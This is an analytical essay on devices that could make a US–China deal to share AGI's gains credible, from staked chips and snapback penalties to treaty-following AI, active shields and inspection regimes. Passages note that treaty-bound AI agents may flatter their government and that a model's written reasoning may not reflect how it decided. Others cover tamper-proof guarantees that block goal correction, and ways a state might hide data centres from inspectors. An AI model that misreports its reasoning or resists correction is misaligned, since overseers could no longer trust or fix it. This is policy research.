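A court may be able to make a newly rich employee pay up, but the United States and China have no court above them. They would have to build their own means of enforcement before either wins the race to AGI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, uses the term "commitment device" for anything that compels a party to keep its word. A soft device changes incentives, for instance by attaching a penalty to cheating. A hard device removes options, as when a general burns the boats his army could have retreated in.

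Soft devices rely on penalties for breaking the terms, but whoever wins the race to AGI may be too strong to penalize. Hard devices avoid that problem by removing the option to break the terms, though the other side has to be sure that the option is gone.

### Growing in step

One approach is to stop either power from getting far enough ahead to break the deal safely. Forethought suggests that both grow in proportion, roughly preserving the balance at signing. If one grew too fast or took more than its share, the other would retaliate. This replaces one large promise with a long series of small ones, as in Schelling's example of donors who take turns giving to the Red Cross.

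For a deal to hold, each side must be able to see what the other has, no single breach can be decisive, and both sides must care enough about the future. Suppose a deal gives each side 10 units a year. A side that cheats gets 15 a year until its rival notices, then 6 a year because its rival retaliates. Both sides value each year's income 10 percent less than the previous year's, so keeping the deal forever is worth 100 units to each. The table shows what happens when one of the conditions fails.

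| Circumstances | Value of cheating | Value of keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|
| The rival notices after one year | 69 | 100 |
| The rival notices only after six years | 102 | 100 |
| The rival notices after one year, but cheating has a 25% chance of winning everything (20 units a year) | 102 | 100 |
| The rival notices after one year, but both sides value each year's income at half the previous year's | 21 | 20 |

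Cheating pays in every row except the first.

The Cold War treaties on nuclear weapons came fairly close to meeting all three conditions. The SALT agreements of the 1970s and the START treaty of 1991 limited weapons that each side could count with satellites and, later, on-site inspections. A few hidden missiles would not have decided a war between countries with thousands of warheads each. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty helped keep this true by limiting defences, since a country that could shoot down the other's surviving missiles might have been tempted to strike first.

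AI fits the conditions much less well. A better algorithm can make a data centre far more capable without changing anything visible by satellite. Forethought grants that a country might secretly amass the technology it needs to break away. Negotiations may also take longer than the race to AGI. START followed nine years of intermittent talks, according to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an AI treaty proposed by If Anyone Builds It.

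### Paying the laggard in technology

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact that needs no outside enforcer. The laggard stops its own research, and in return the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing permanently.

The leader gains because it is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both also have fewer accidents, because only the leader tries out new technology and the laggard receives designs that have already worked.

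The pact can fail if the gap between the leader and the laggard is too small or too large. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to overtake, while a leader that is far ahead has little to fear from a race and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a country that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of producing transformative AI, so a country working alone would need 25 periods on average. Afterwards the winner gains 1 unit per period and the loser loses 4. The pact holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race.

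The window can be wider than this. If ordinary AI brings only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up anyway. If the benefits are very large, the pact fails at every gap, because each side wants the latest technology for itself whatever happens in the race. Higher stakes can help the pact. If the loser in the example loses only 1 unit per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader no longer minds a race enough to share anything.

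Governments would struggle to tell whether they were inside the window. Trump said the American lead was one to two years, but nobody knows how many discoveries that represents, or how to count them.

If the leader paid the laggard in money instead of technology, the gap between them would grow, because only the leader would keep making discoveries. Eventually the laggard may be so far behind that it would not race even without the payments, and the leader would then stop them. Expecting this, the laggard would start racing shortly before that point. Expecting that, the leader would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so neither side would sign the agreement in the first place. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race.

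Stafford and Trager also find that the pact can hold despite poor monitoring. Even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, the laggard may find cheating unattractive if transformative AI is far off, or if accidents are likely and would reveal the cheating. If the laggard cannot see what the leader discovers, the leader can share one discovery on a fixed schedule instead.

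Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons technology, but many countries without such weapons refused to accept permanent inferiority without something in return. The superpowers added terms on sharing civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Several of these countries were close enough to building a bomb that the superpowers had reason to offer concessions, and most were far enough away to accept them. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty is probably part of the reason, though Stafford and Trager cite studies that found countries were more likely to seek a bomb if they had received civilian nuclear help.

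The pact ends when the leader reaches AGI, which seriously limits its use for governing conduct after that point. The leader keeps its last discovery, and the laggard bears the loss in every later period. A laggard that signs agrees to lose the race in return for better technology in the meantime, so it would need some other device to protect it from the winner.

### Putting something at stake

In escrow, the earlier example of a reducible cost, a state leaves assets with a third party as a pledge of good conduct. Patell and Guest point out that it is hard to say when the state should get the assets back. If the date is fixed, the state can behave well until then and attack the next day.

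Their most promising answer is for the state to stake something it can use without ever getting it back. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and run them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the third party holding the assets could return them some years after the United States reached a given level of AI, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

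The stake would have to be very large. In Forethought's two-state example, each side is entitled to 5,000 of the 10,000 units. If seizing the loser's half would destroy a tenth of the total, a winner that cheats ends up with 9,000 units instead of 5,000. Deterring a risk-neutral winner would therefore take a stake of at least 4,000 units, or four fifths of its legitimate share. If the winner had a one-in-five chance of recapturing the stake, it would have to put up all 5,000.

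Chips suit this purpose better than money because they become more useful as AI improves, but they also become outdated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the performance of chips per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a new chip five years from now would do about ten times as much work as a new chip today with the same electricity, so the winner would have to keep sending its newest chips abroad. Patell and Guest also suggest staking things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. However, a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to recover an artifact, even one as prized as the Declaration of Independence.

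A winner could try to take its chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the winner would have to strike the host and the rival at once. But destroying the chips would mean angering the most powerful state in history for the rival's sake, and the host might prefer to do nothing.

Automatic penalties are meant to remove that choice. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any party to the deal could report that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. UN sanctions would then return, or "snap back", unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here it could only veto the resolution to keep them lifted, so it could not block their return on its own.

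Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them. Their return was automatic, but each government still had to apply them.

A device for AGI would have to automate the penalty itself. Patell and Guest's example is a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. Forethought imagines AI systems that retaliate even when a human leader would see no point. It compares them to the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack, but the AI systems could answer a small breach with a small response.

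Such a system would be dangerous. If it had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in twenty years would be 18 percent. A rival might also fake the signal to disarm the country that installed the system. An override would reduce these risks, but a government determined to cheat would use it. Locking the data centres for a month instead of destroying them would mean less harm from a mistake, but it would also weaken the penalty for cheating.

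A party may have simpler ways to get around a commitment device. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that if a commitment depends on an AI agent acting in a certain way, the agent's user can shut it down. Devices that work also make threats as believable as promises, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions automated blackmail campaigns as one possible misuse.

### AI that refuses to break the treaty

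A government is most likely to keep a promise that it has no means of breaking. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose that states use AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for relevant provisions, interpret them and estimate the chance that its action would breach them. It would refuse if that chance were above an agreed limit. When the text was unclear, it could consult the rulings of an arbitration body.

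Maas and Olasunkanmi think such agents could make it almost impossible to revoke a promise to share the benefits of AI. Human officials can also refuse illegal orders, but a government can replace them with people who will obey.

AI already reasons fairly well about international law. In a 2025 student competition, judges gave some AI-written legal arguments average to superior marks without knowing that AI had written them, although they found the substantive analysis weaker than the organisation. It is less clear that an agent would apply the law honestly. *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that the proposal assumes an agent can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. Models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so each government's agents might favour interpretations that suit that government. A model's written reasoning may also differ from how it reached its conclusion.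 Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties could test the agents until both parties accept their judgments, even if neither understands how the agents make them.

Lawyers will recognise some of the loopholes. An agent might conclude that the treaty binds only states, not agents, so the text would have to name the agents it covers. A government might pass a forbidden task to a department whose agents the agreement does not cover.

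How quickly a rival would notice a breach depends on what the treaty requires. A missed payment would be obvious within days. A cyberattack is much harder to trace, and a ban on using AI to speed up AI research could be broken inside a government network for a long time before anyone found out. Treaty-following AI is therefore easier to trust with sharing money than with military restraint.

The parties could also build limits into the hardware. "Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" are proposed mechanisms in or around AI chips that would enforce agreed rules on what the chips run. For example, they could prevent a country from running models with certain dangerous abilities. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop.

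### Weapons that can only defend

Weapons could be built so that their owner can use them for defence but not for attack. The engineer Eric Drexler described such weapons, "active shields", in 1987. An active shield would fire only if its sensors showed that an enemy had attacked first. The electronic locks on American nuclear weapons are a modest precedent. They stop individuals from using the weapons without authorisation, but they do not restrain the government as a whole.

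The rival would need to be sure that the weapons really were shields, that nobody could remove the restriction, and that shields made up most of the owner's arsenal. A thousand shields would do little to reassure the rival if the owner also had a hundred ordinary missiles that could win a war.

The shield must also be hard to fool. Its owner could fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep it locked. In negotiations, each side would have a reason to push for a test that it secretly knew how to cheat. Patell and Guest think a geographic limit would be more robust, because a missile that shuts down over the rival's territory only has to determine its own location.

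Even a perfect shield could be destabilising, as missile defences can be, because its owner might feel safe enough to use its other weapons. Active shields therefore make sense only alongside strict limits on all other weapons.

### The problem of successors

All these limits have to carry over to later systems. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on a successor unless it will carry the same guarantee, including the one about its own successors.

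The guarantee would have to be extremely reliable to survive an intelligence explosion. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of passing it on intact, the guarantee has only a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations. At 99 percent per generation, that chance rises to 90 percent.

A guarantee that nobody can remove would also make it harder to correct mistakes in the AI's goals, and many safety researchers think it is essential to be able to correct them. People could still build an unrestricted system without help from the restricted ones. An automatic penalty could cover this as well, for example by disabling a country's existing AI if inspectors found it building a system without the limits, but only if they found the new system in time.

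### A joint enforcer

The parties could create a body strong enough to punish either of them. Forethought imagines the United States and China jointly building an impartial military, controlled by AI systems bound to enforce their deal.

The enforcer might not need to be very large. If it sides with the victim of a breach, it only has to make up the difference in strength between the two parties:

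enforcer's strength > stronger party's strength − weaker party's strength

If two powers each have 45 percent of all military strength and an enforcer has 10, the enforcer and the victim of any cheating together outweigh the cheat by 55 to 45. If the powers have 60 and 30 percent, the enforcer and the weaker power together have only 40, too little to outweigh the stronger one. The enforcer would have to grow as fast as the gap between the two powers, so it would need AI about as good as the leader's.

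The same arithmetic makes the enforcer worth capturing, because when two powers are equal, whoever controls the enforcer's 10 percent controls the world. Forethought thinks this risk has always made a world police force unworkable, but that AI could make one workable, because the two sides could design the enforcer's motives together, check them and make them tamper-proof. This seems optimistic while developers still cannot reliably make models follow the specifications written for them.

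Somebody would also have to decide when the enforcer acts. If each power has a veto, the one that cheats will use it, as Russia did in the Security Council over Ukraine. Without vetoes, both powers would be leaving the final decision about war to a machine. A rule like the snapback in the Iran nuclear deal might be a workable compromise. The enforcer would act on a complaint from either side unless both agreed to stop it. But a false complaint could then start a war.

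### A joint AGI project

Goldstein and Salib, in a 2025 proposal cited by Forethought, suggest that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly. If two powers built AGI together, neither would have to beat the other to it. Forethought compares this to the early European Union, whose members merged functions such as trade policy partly to make war between them harder to imagine.

A joint project addresses the commitment problem more directly than most other devices, because both sides own the result from the start and the winner has nothing to hand over later. It is also relatively easy to monitor. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states can already verify agreements to pool AI resources, since shared institutions normally give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing them.

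The hard part of a joint project is sharing control. The country that hosts the data centres could seize them. If the data centres were divided between the two countries, each country might be able to copy the finished system and use its copy however it liked. Each government would want a veto over dangerous uses, but either could then block useful ones too, and might demand concessions for allowing them. Splitting the model so that neither side had all of it could reduce the risk of theft, but both would still have to trust that no engineer had put the parts together.

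The partners would also have to stop competing outside the joint project. A government that suspected its partner of secretly running a better project would probably start one too, and the joint project would then matter less than the race between the secret ones.

### Limiting how long the promise lasts

A short-term promise is easier to keep than a permanent one. Forethought suggests that a first deal could cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest later. In Fearon's bargaining model, limiting the deal in this way should also shorten the delay before signing.

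The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a possible review after 30 years. The signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and Forethought thinks the provision may have made the treaty possible. The treaty stayed in force after the 30 years, so a country that wanted different terms had to persuade the others.

A deal that expires gives both sides a reason to race for a strong position before the renewal. It also provides less of the insurance that made the deal worthwhile. Suppose the United States and China start at even odds, agree to renegotiate later, and will then split evenly whatever surplus remains. Under Forethought's logarithmic utility function, the deal's value to each today depends on how lopsided the race has become by the time they renegotiate.

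| Leader's chance of winning at renewal | Leader's new share | Laggard's new share | What the deal is worth to each side today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,587 |
| 99% | 9,560 | 440 | 2,052 |
| The race is over | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

Renewing the deal at 90 percent odds reduces its value to each side by only 8 percent, which may be worth accepting for the chance to correct mistakes. If the parties renew after the race is over, they get no more than they would expect from racing. They should therefore renegotiate before either pulls far ahead, but they can't know when that will be. It would be safer to follow the Antarctic model and let the old terms continue until both agree to change them, although a winner could still ignore them.

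### What inspectors can and cannot find out

Almost all these devices work only if a rival can check them. Harack and colleagues assessed several kinds of agreement as of July 2025, and again assuming governments spend five years working seriously on verification.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | Verifiable after five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
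| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The proposed method for data centres would let a country prove that it is following the rules without revealing its models. As a system runs, its hardware produces short codes that depend on the exact data and programs it uses. The country later supplies those data and programs to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. This centre checks them against the codes and runs the agreed tests, and the inspectors see only the results. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make AI governance credible without exposing state or company secrets.

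*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check on large AI projects: security features in chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each had an even chance of catching a violation and they were fully independent, all six would miss it only 1.6 percent of the time. But many of the technical methods do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. The methods that rely on people are available sooner, but they work poorly if everyone involved is too loyal or frightened to talk.

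Active shields would be among the hardest devices to verify. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for mobile AI weapons to remain hard to verify even after years of work, because armies will not let rivals examine the software in their drones.

It is harder still to prove that no secret system exists, because inspectors can only check the data centres they know about. Analysts could look for unexplained power use, since a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which were released in 2022, draws about 130 megawatts, and only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some naval reactors produce as much power as such a cluster needs, so a government might be able to run a secret cluster without using the grid. Better algorithms and chips will also reduce the size of the site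 it has to hide.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a country could evade an AI treaty by hiding a data center underwater. The sea would hide the heat well, but satellites and ship tracking could reveal the construction. Technicians would also struggle to make repairs, and large training runs can be interrupted often. When Meta trained one of its large models on 16,384 chips, interruptions came about every three hours. They think a cheat would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory, but they could not rule out the underwater option completely.

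A search that finds nothing is still useful evidence. Suppose China thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the United States has a secret system, and that a search would have an 80 percent chance of finding one if it existed. If the search finds nothing, China should lower its estimate to about 5 percent. That would reassure most governments, but the government in the earlier example would go to war over a 3 percent risk of subjugation, so 5 percent would still be too high if it assumed that a secret system meant subjugation.

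### Which devices would outlast a decisive advantage

The table assumes that one side has a decisive strategic advantage and would like to break its word. Inspections would then be little help to the side that is behind, because it could no longer respond to what they found. The devices most likely to work would be built into the winner's own systems or would keep any one side from holding the advantage alone. Governments have the least experience with these kinds of devices.

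| Device | Would it still work? | Why it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in step | No | Retaliation no longer hurts the winner |
| Technology-sharing pact | No | The race is over, so the laggard cannot threaten to resume it |
| Chips housed abroad | Perhaps briefly | The winner recaptures them, or builds enough chips at home |
| Automatic penalties | Only if the winner cannot switch them off | The winner disables the trigger or accepts the damage |
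| Treaty-following AI and hardware limits | Yes, if they cover every powerful system | The winner removes the limits or builds a system without them |
| Active shields | Yes, if the winner has few other weapons | The winner builds ordinary weapons |
| Joint enforcer | Only if its AI keeps pace with the winner's | The winner overpowers or captures it |
| Joint AGI project | Yes, while both sides control it | One side seizes or copies the system |
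| Limited terms with review | No | The winner waits for the terms to expire, or ignores them |

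## When binding early does harm

The devices most likely to hold a winner to its promises are also the hardest to undo if those promises prove foolish. Patell and Guest warn that a technique for making AI systems permanently respect other countries' sovereignty could just as easily lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. Early commitments can do harm in several other ways, though some of these objections have better answers than others.

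### Bad luck and bad judgement

Some regret is normal with insurance. In Forethought's two-state example, a winner that has to hand over half the prize may wish it had never signed, but the deal was reasonable given what it knew at the time.

Bad judgement is a separate problem. Suppose China puts its chance of winning the race at 10 percent when the available evidence supports 40 percent. It would accept a deal that gives it 20 units, because racing seems to be worth only 2.5 units. At 40 percent, racing is worth about 40 units, so accepting the deal is a mistake whoever would win. If China then loses the race, it will have 20 units instead of 1 and may never notice the mistake.

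Forethought's example of bad judgement is Russia's privatisation in the 1990s. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. The vouchers were not the only cause, since in 1995 the government also let a few banks cheaply acquire stakes in some of its most valuable companies in return for loans. Some people may have been right to sell their vouchers, since they needed food more than shares, but many did not understand, as the buyers did, what they were giving up.

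Someone who cannot imagine what they would do with a thousand times their present wealth may likewise sell their claim on the world after AGI for very little. If AI does most of the work by then, they will not be able to earn back what they gave up. Governments could make similar mistakes, especially if officials rely on AI advice they do not fully trust or understand.

People may also change their minds about what matters. Forethought imagines a trade between Ava and Ben, who each expect to have 50 units of resources. There is a 10 percent chance that a certain moral theory proves correct, in which case resources can do 100 times as much good. Ben has no strong moral views, so he sells Ava everything he would have if the theory proves correct, in return for 6 extra units if it doesn't. By his present values he gains slightly, because his expected holding rises from 50 units to 50.4. But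 if the theory proves correct and convinces him too, he will have nothing left when he most wants to do good.

Governments could partly answer this objection by studying the prize carefully before signing, as long as the race stays close. Insurance works only if the parties don't know who will win, but they can know a great deal about what the winner will get. They still could not learn what their grandchildren will value.

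Racing can lock in bad decisions as well. If one power takes everything, it can impose its values on everybody, and nobody can leave for a different system. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping humanity's options open by delaying decisions about space and preventing autocracy after AGI. A deal that divides space between two powers would help prevent autocracy, but it would also settle decisions about space early. On balance it probably leaves more options open than a race with one winner, because two systems can at least learn from each other and trade.

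### A future that belongs to others

Almost four fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. An AI catastrophe would kill them too, so they bear much of the risk of the race without any say in it. They also have a legal claim to some of the gains. Most of the resources anyone could ever use are in space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which both countries have joined, bars states from claiming territory there.

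In September 2026, 22 leaders of other countries, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want stronger oversight of AI "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits". They also ask UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds. Their request is fairly modest, since they did not ask for a fixed share of the gains or a promise that the winner would leave them alone.

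Neither the United States nor China signed. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, warns that the two countries' private talks about strategic stability could become an effort to set rules for everyone else. It also notes that competition between them gives countries like India some leverage. A deal to share the future would remove much of that leverage, because the two powers would no longer be competing for other countries' support. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, argues that Europe is also left out, although it has the most complete set of AI rules.

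The two powers could give everyone else a generous share and still do well themselves. The table shows the results in Forethought's model if they set aside part of the 10,000 units for everyone else and split the rest evenly.

| Set aside for everyone else | Left for each power | Odds at which both powers still prefer the deal to racing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,000 | 8% to 92% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 9% to 91% |
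| 50% | 2,500 | 15% to 85% |
| 78%, roughly their share of population | 1,100 | 24% to 76% |

Setting aside a tenth of the gains for other countries hardly affects the deal between the two powers, and even dividing the gains by population could suit both if the race is close. Both results depend on the model's assumption that states are extremely risk-averse. They also show only that the powers could include other countries, which have little means of making them do so.

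Such a deal could also harm citizens of the two powers, because a promise not to threaten another government's survival helps keep that government in power. If AI can replace soldiers, police and taxpayers, a government guaranteed half of the future may not need its people's consent. A dictator could mistreat the people in his half for as long as the deal lasted, and the other power would have promised not to interfere.

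Such a deal would probably entrench both governments somewhat, but agreements between governments do not always do this. The Soviet Union signed several major arms treaties with the United States and still collapsed, because none of them protected it from its own people. The parties could likewise promise not to attack each other but make no promise to help each other stay in power. They could also require each legislature to approve the deal, although this would mean much less in China than in the United States.

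Later generations cannot consent to commitments made before they are born. Governments often bind their successors, who can usually repeal what they dislike, but successors could not repeal terms that tamper-proof AI enforces. The LessWrong post *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* makes a related objection to the epilogue of *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the distribution of wealth before AGI becomes permanent property rights over cosmic resources. Its author suspects that people would be much more open to redistribution if AI ended their chance of getting ahead by working. The same objection would apply to a treaty that divided space according to the strength of two governments in 2026.

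### Extortion and commitment races

Someone who can make binding promises can also make binding threats. The game of chicken shows why this is dangerous. Two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. If neither does, they crash and each loses 10. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Each driver would like to be the first to do this.

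Suppose that when both try this, there is a 5 percent chance that they do it at the same moment and crash. Otherwise, each is equally likely to be first. When both try, each driver loses 0.5 on average, which is worse than if both kept their steering wheels and swerved. But a driver who holds back while the other commits loses 1, and one who commits alone gains 1. Each driver therefore does better by trying, whatever the other does.

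Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose actions entirely by their expected consequences can get caught in commitment races. They want to bind themselves as early as possible, before they have thought enough about what they are committing to, and the results can be disastrous. He worries especially about AI systems that can modify themselves, since they may be able to make unbreakable promises much more easily than people can.

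The insurance argument makes this worry more serious, because the more both sides need a deal, the more one of them can demand. At even odds, each state in Forethought's example would accept anything above 100 units. If the United States could bind itself to race unless it got 9,800, China would do better to take the remaining 200 than to refuse. But if China had bound itself to the same demand before hearing about the American demand, both would have to race.

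Less greedy parties can also make incompatible commitments. One might bind itself to accept no less than 60 percent of the gains because it is ahead, and the other to accept no less than half because equal shares seem fair. Both positions are reasonable, but they add up to 110 percent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* identifies this as a possible cause of conflict, since there may be several rational but incompatible ways to settle a dispute.

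A treaty avoids most of the problem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes unilateral commitments, which one party can make alone, from multilateral ones, which take effect only when every party consents. A treaty is multilateral, so signing it first gives no advantage. A unilateral promise to share or not to attack is also fairly safe, because it demands nothing from anyone. Unilateral demands are the dangerous commitments. Governments could agree not to make them, or to wait some months before any new demand becomes binding so that each side can still withdraw.

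A state can also make extortion unprofitable by refusing unfair offers some of the time. Suppose that the United States demands 7,000 units when China considers 5,000 fair. If China has an 8 percent chance of refusing, the United States does slightly worse on average than if it had asked for 5,000, because a refusal leads to a race. China would still accept most of the time, so this policy is much less dangerous than refusing every unfair offer. But the two sides may disagree about what is fair. If the United States believes that it deserves 7,000, it may see China's policy as the extortion and adopt a similar one.

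### False reassurance

In the signalling game, an aggressive leader imitates a restrained one until it has AGI. If the laggard is deceived, it may neglect its own defence.

Suppose the laggard would lose 100 if the leader subjugated it, and can spend 5 on defences that would halve the risk. The defences are worth buying if the risk is above 10 percent. If the true risk is 36 percent, the laggard's expected loss is 23 with the defences, including the 5 spent on them, and 36 without. An empty promise that persuades the laggard that the risk is only 8 percent will lead it to forgo the defences, which raises its expected loss by 13.

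The leader's deception would be a serious wrong as well as a strategic danger. Most of its victims would be ordinary citizens of the laggard, who had no part in deciding whether to trust the promise. It would also make any remaining rivals less likely to believe honest leaders afterwards.

An assurance can prevent a war without persuading the laggard to give up its defences. If war would mean a loss of 30 for the laggard, it does best to attack when it puts the risk above 50 percent, buy the defences between 10 and 50 percent, and do neither below 10 percent. A promise that lowers its estimate from 60 to 30 percent would prevent the attack, but the laggard would still buy the defences. This also supports Patell and Guest's point that partial reassurance may be enough. Leaders should probably avoid promising more than they can prove, and laggards should keep whatever protection they can while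 they wait.

The understanding between the United States and China about military AI seems unlikely to have misled either government so far. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US treasury secretary said that the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy and that American labs needed to keep their lead. A few days earlier, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. China would hardly mistake the understanding for a general promise of restraint. But members of the public who hear that the two leaders agreed to keep humans in charge might conclude that the race is under control.

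### What the safeguards cost in credibility

Safeguards can limit the damage from a bad deal, but many also let the winner escape it. A laggard has to judge each safeguard by how a winner acting in bad faith could use it.

A limit on how much anyone can commit does well on this test. Forethought suggests people might be allowed to commit no more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. If the two states adopted a similar limit, the winner would keep 9,000 units and give the loser 1,000. If each side is equally likely to win and has logarithmic utility, this deal is worth 3,000 units to each, compared with 5,000 for an even split and 100 for racing.

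The smaller promise is also easier to believe, because the winner would gain only 1,000 units by breaking it. If the loser already held its share, a war that destroyed a tenth of the total would wipe out that gain. The main drawback is that a loser with a ninth of the winner's resources may not feel safe. A leader that does not mind risk would still race almost as hard as before.

Review dates let the parties correct mistakes and can make them more willing to sign. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* gives the example of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent terms started after five years, and those terms came into force four years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States in Intelsat. In the AI race, though,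 a party that has pulled ahead by the time of the review can demand better terms.

The terms could also take effect later. A forum post, *how to make the future better*, suggests that rules for space might apply only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy has reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. If neither happened, nobody would have given up anything. The parties would need a trigger that the leader could not hide or dispute, which favours the economic threshold.

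Allowing a deal to be voided is the most dangerous safeguard. Courts can already release people from contracts signed under duress or because of certain mistakes, but not for poor judgement alone. Forethought suggests broader grounds, under which a future AI model could void a deal if it found that one side had seriously misjudged the terms, given what that side could have known at the time. The winner would have an enormous incentive to claim that it had misjudged them. The table shows how much the even split is worth when both sides are equally likely to win and the winner has some chance of escaping the deal.

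| Chance that the winner gets the deal voided | What the deal is worth to each side today |
|---|---|
| None | 5,000 units |
| 10% | 3,381 |
| 25% | 1,880 |
| 50% | 707 |

A small chance that the winner escapes the deal is tolerable, but a large one destroys most of the insurance the deal provides. The parties could let only the poorer side ask to void the deal. That would stop the winner from abusing the clause, but it would also leave the winner without a remedy if the other side had deceived it. Duress is a further problem, because a treaty is void under international law if one state obtained it by threatening unlawful force. A laggard that gets its share by threatening to bomb data centres may therefore be giving the winner a legal excuse to keep everything.

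Minimum guarantees for everyone weaken credibility less, because they give the winner no new way to escape its commitments. They protect people who sign foolish deals as well as those who were never asked to sign. A guarantee should be a share of the total instead of a fixed sum, which could become trivial as the economy grows. But most recipients could not enforce it. They would depend on each power to object if the other stopped paying, and the two powers might both prefer to stop.

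Forethought also suggests that early deals could settle who owns future resources without settling how anyone will use them. This would leave the hardest moral questions for later and give each side's descendants more freedom to change course. But if either power could turn its 5,000 units into weapons, the other would have to do the same, and the deal would reassure neither. A ban on the most threatening uses therefore seems necessary from the start, even if it requires inspections that governments would rather avoid. The ban could also cover the worst abuses of the people living in each half.

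Finally, Forethought considers letting people make these deals only if they can show that they understand them. For governments, this might mean publishing an independent analysis and holding a long debate before ratification. This would delay the deal but wouldn't make it less credible once it was in force.

### Waiting is also a choice

These objections are decisive when governments can wait until they are wiser and then make the same deal. Decisions about how people should live in other solar systems, for example, can be left until later with little loss. But governments can insure against losing the race only while each side might still lose. Forethought concludes that people must make such deals "early, or never".

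How long the parties should wait depends on how quickly they are learning and how soon the race might end. Suppose a sound deal is worth 5,000 units to each side and a badly designed one only 500. If they sign now, there is a 20 percent chance that they get the design wrong. If they wait a year, that chance falls to 10 percent, but one side may win in the meantime, which would rule out a deal. Assuming even odds of winning the race and logarithmic utility, waiting is worthwhile only if the race has less than about a 6 percent chance of ending within the year.

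A government that thinks AGI is decades away should therefore take its time negotiating a deal. One that thinks a rival could win the race within a few years may do better to accept an imperfect deal now, particularly if it divides only part of the gains and leaves the rest for later.
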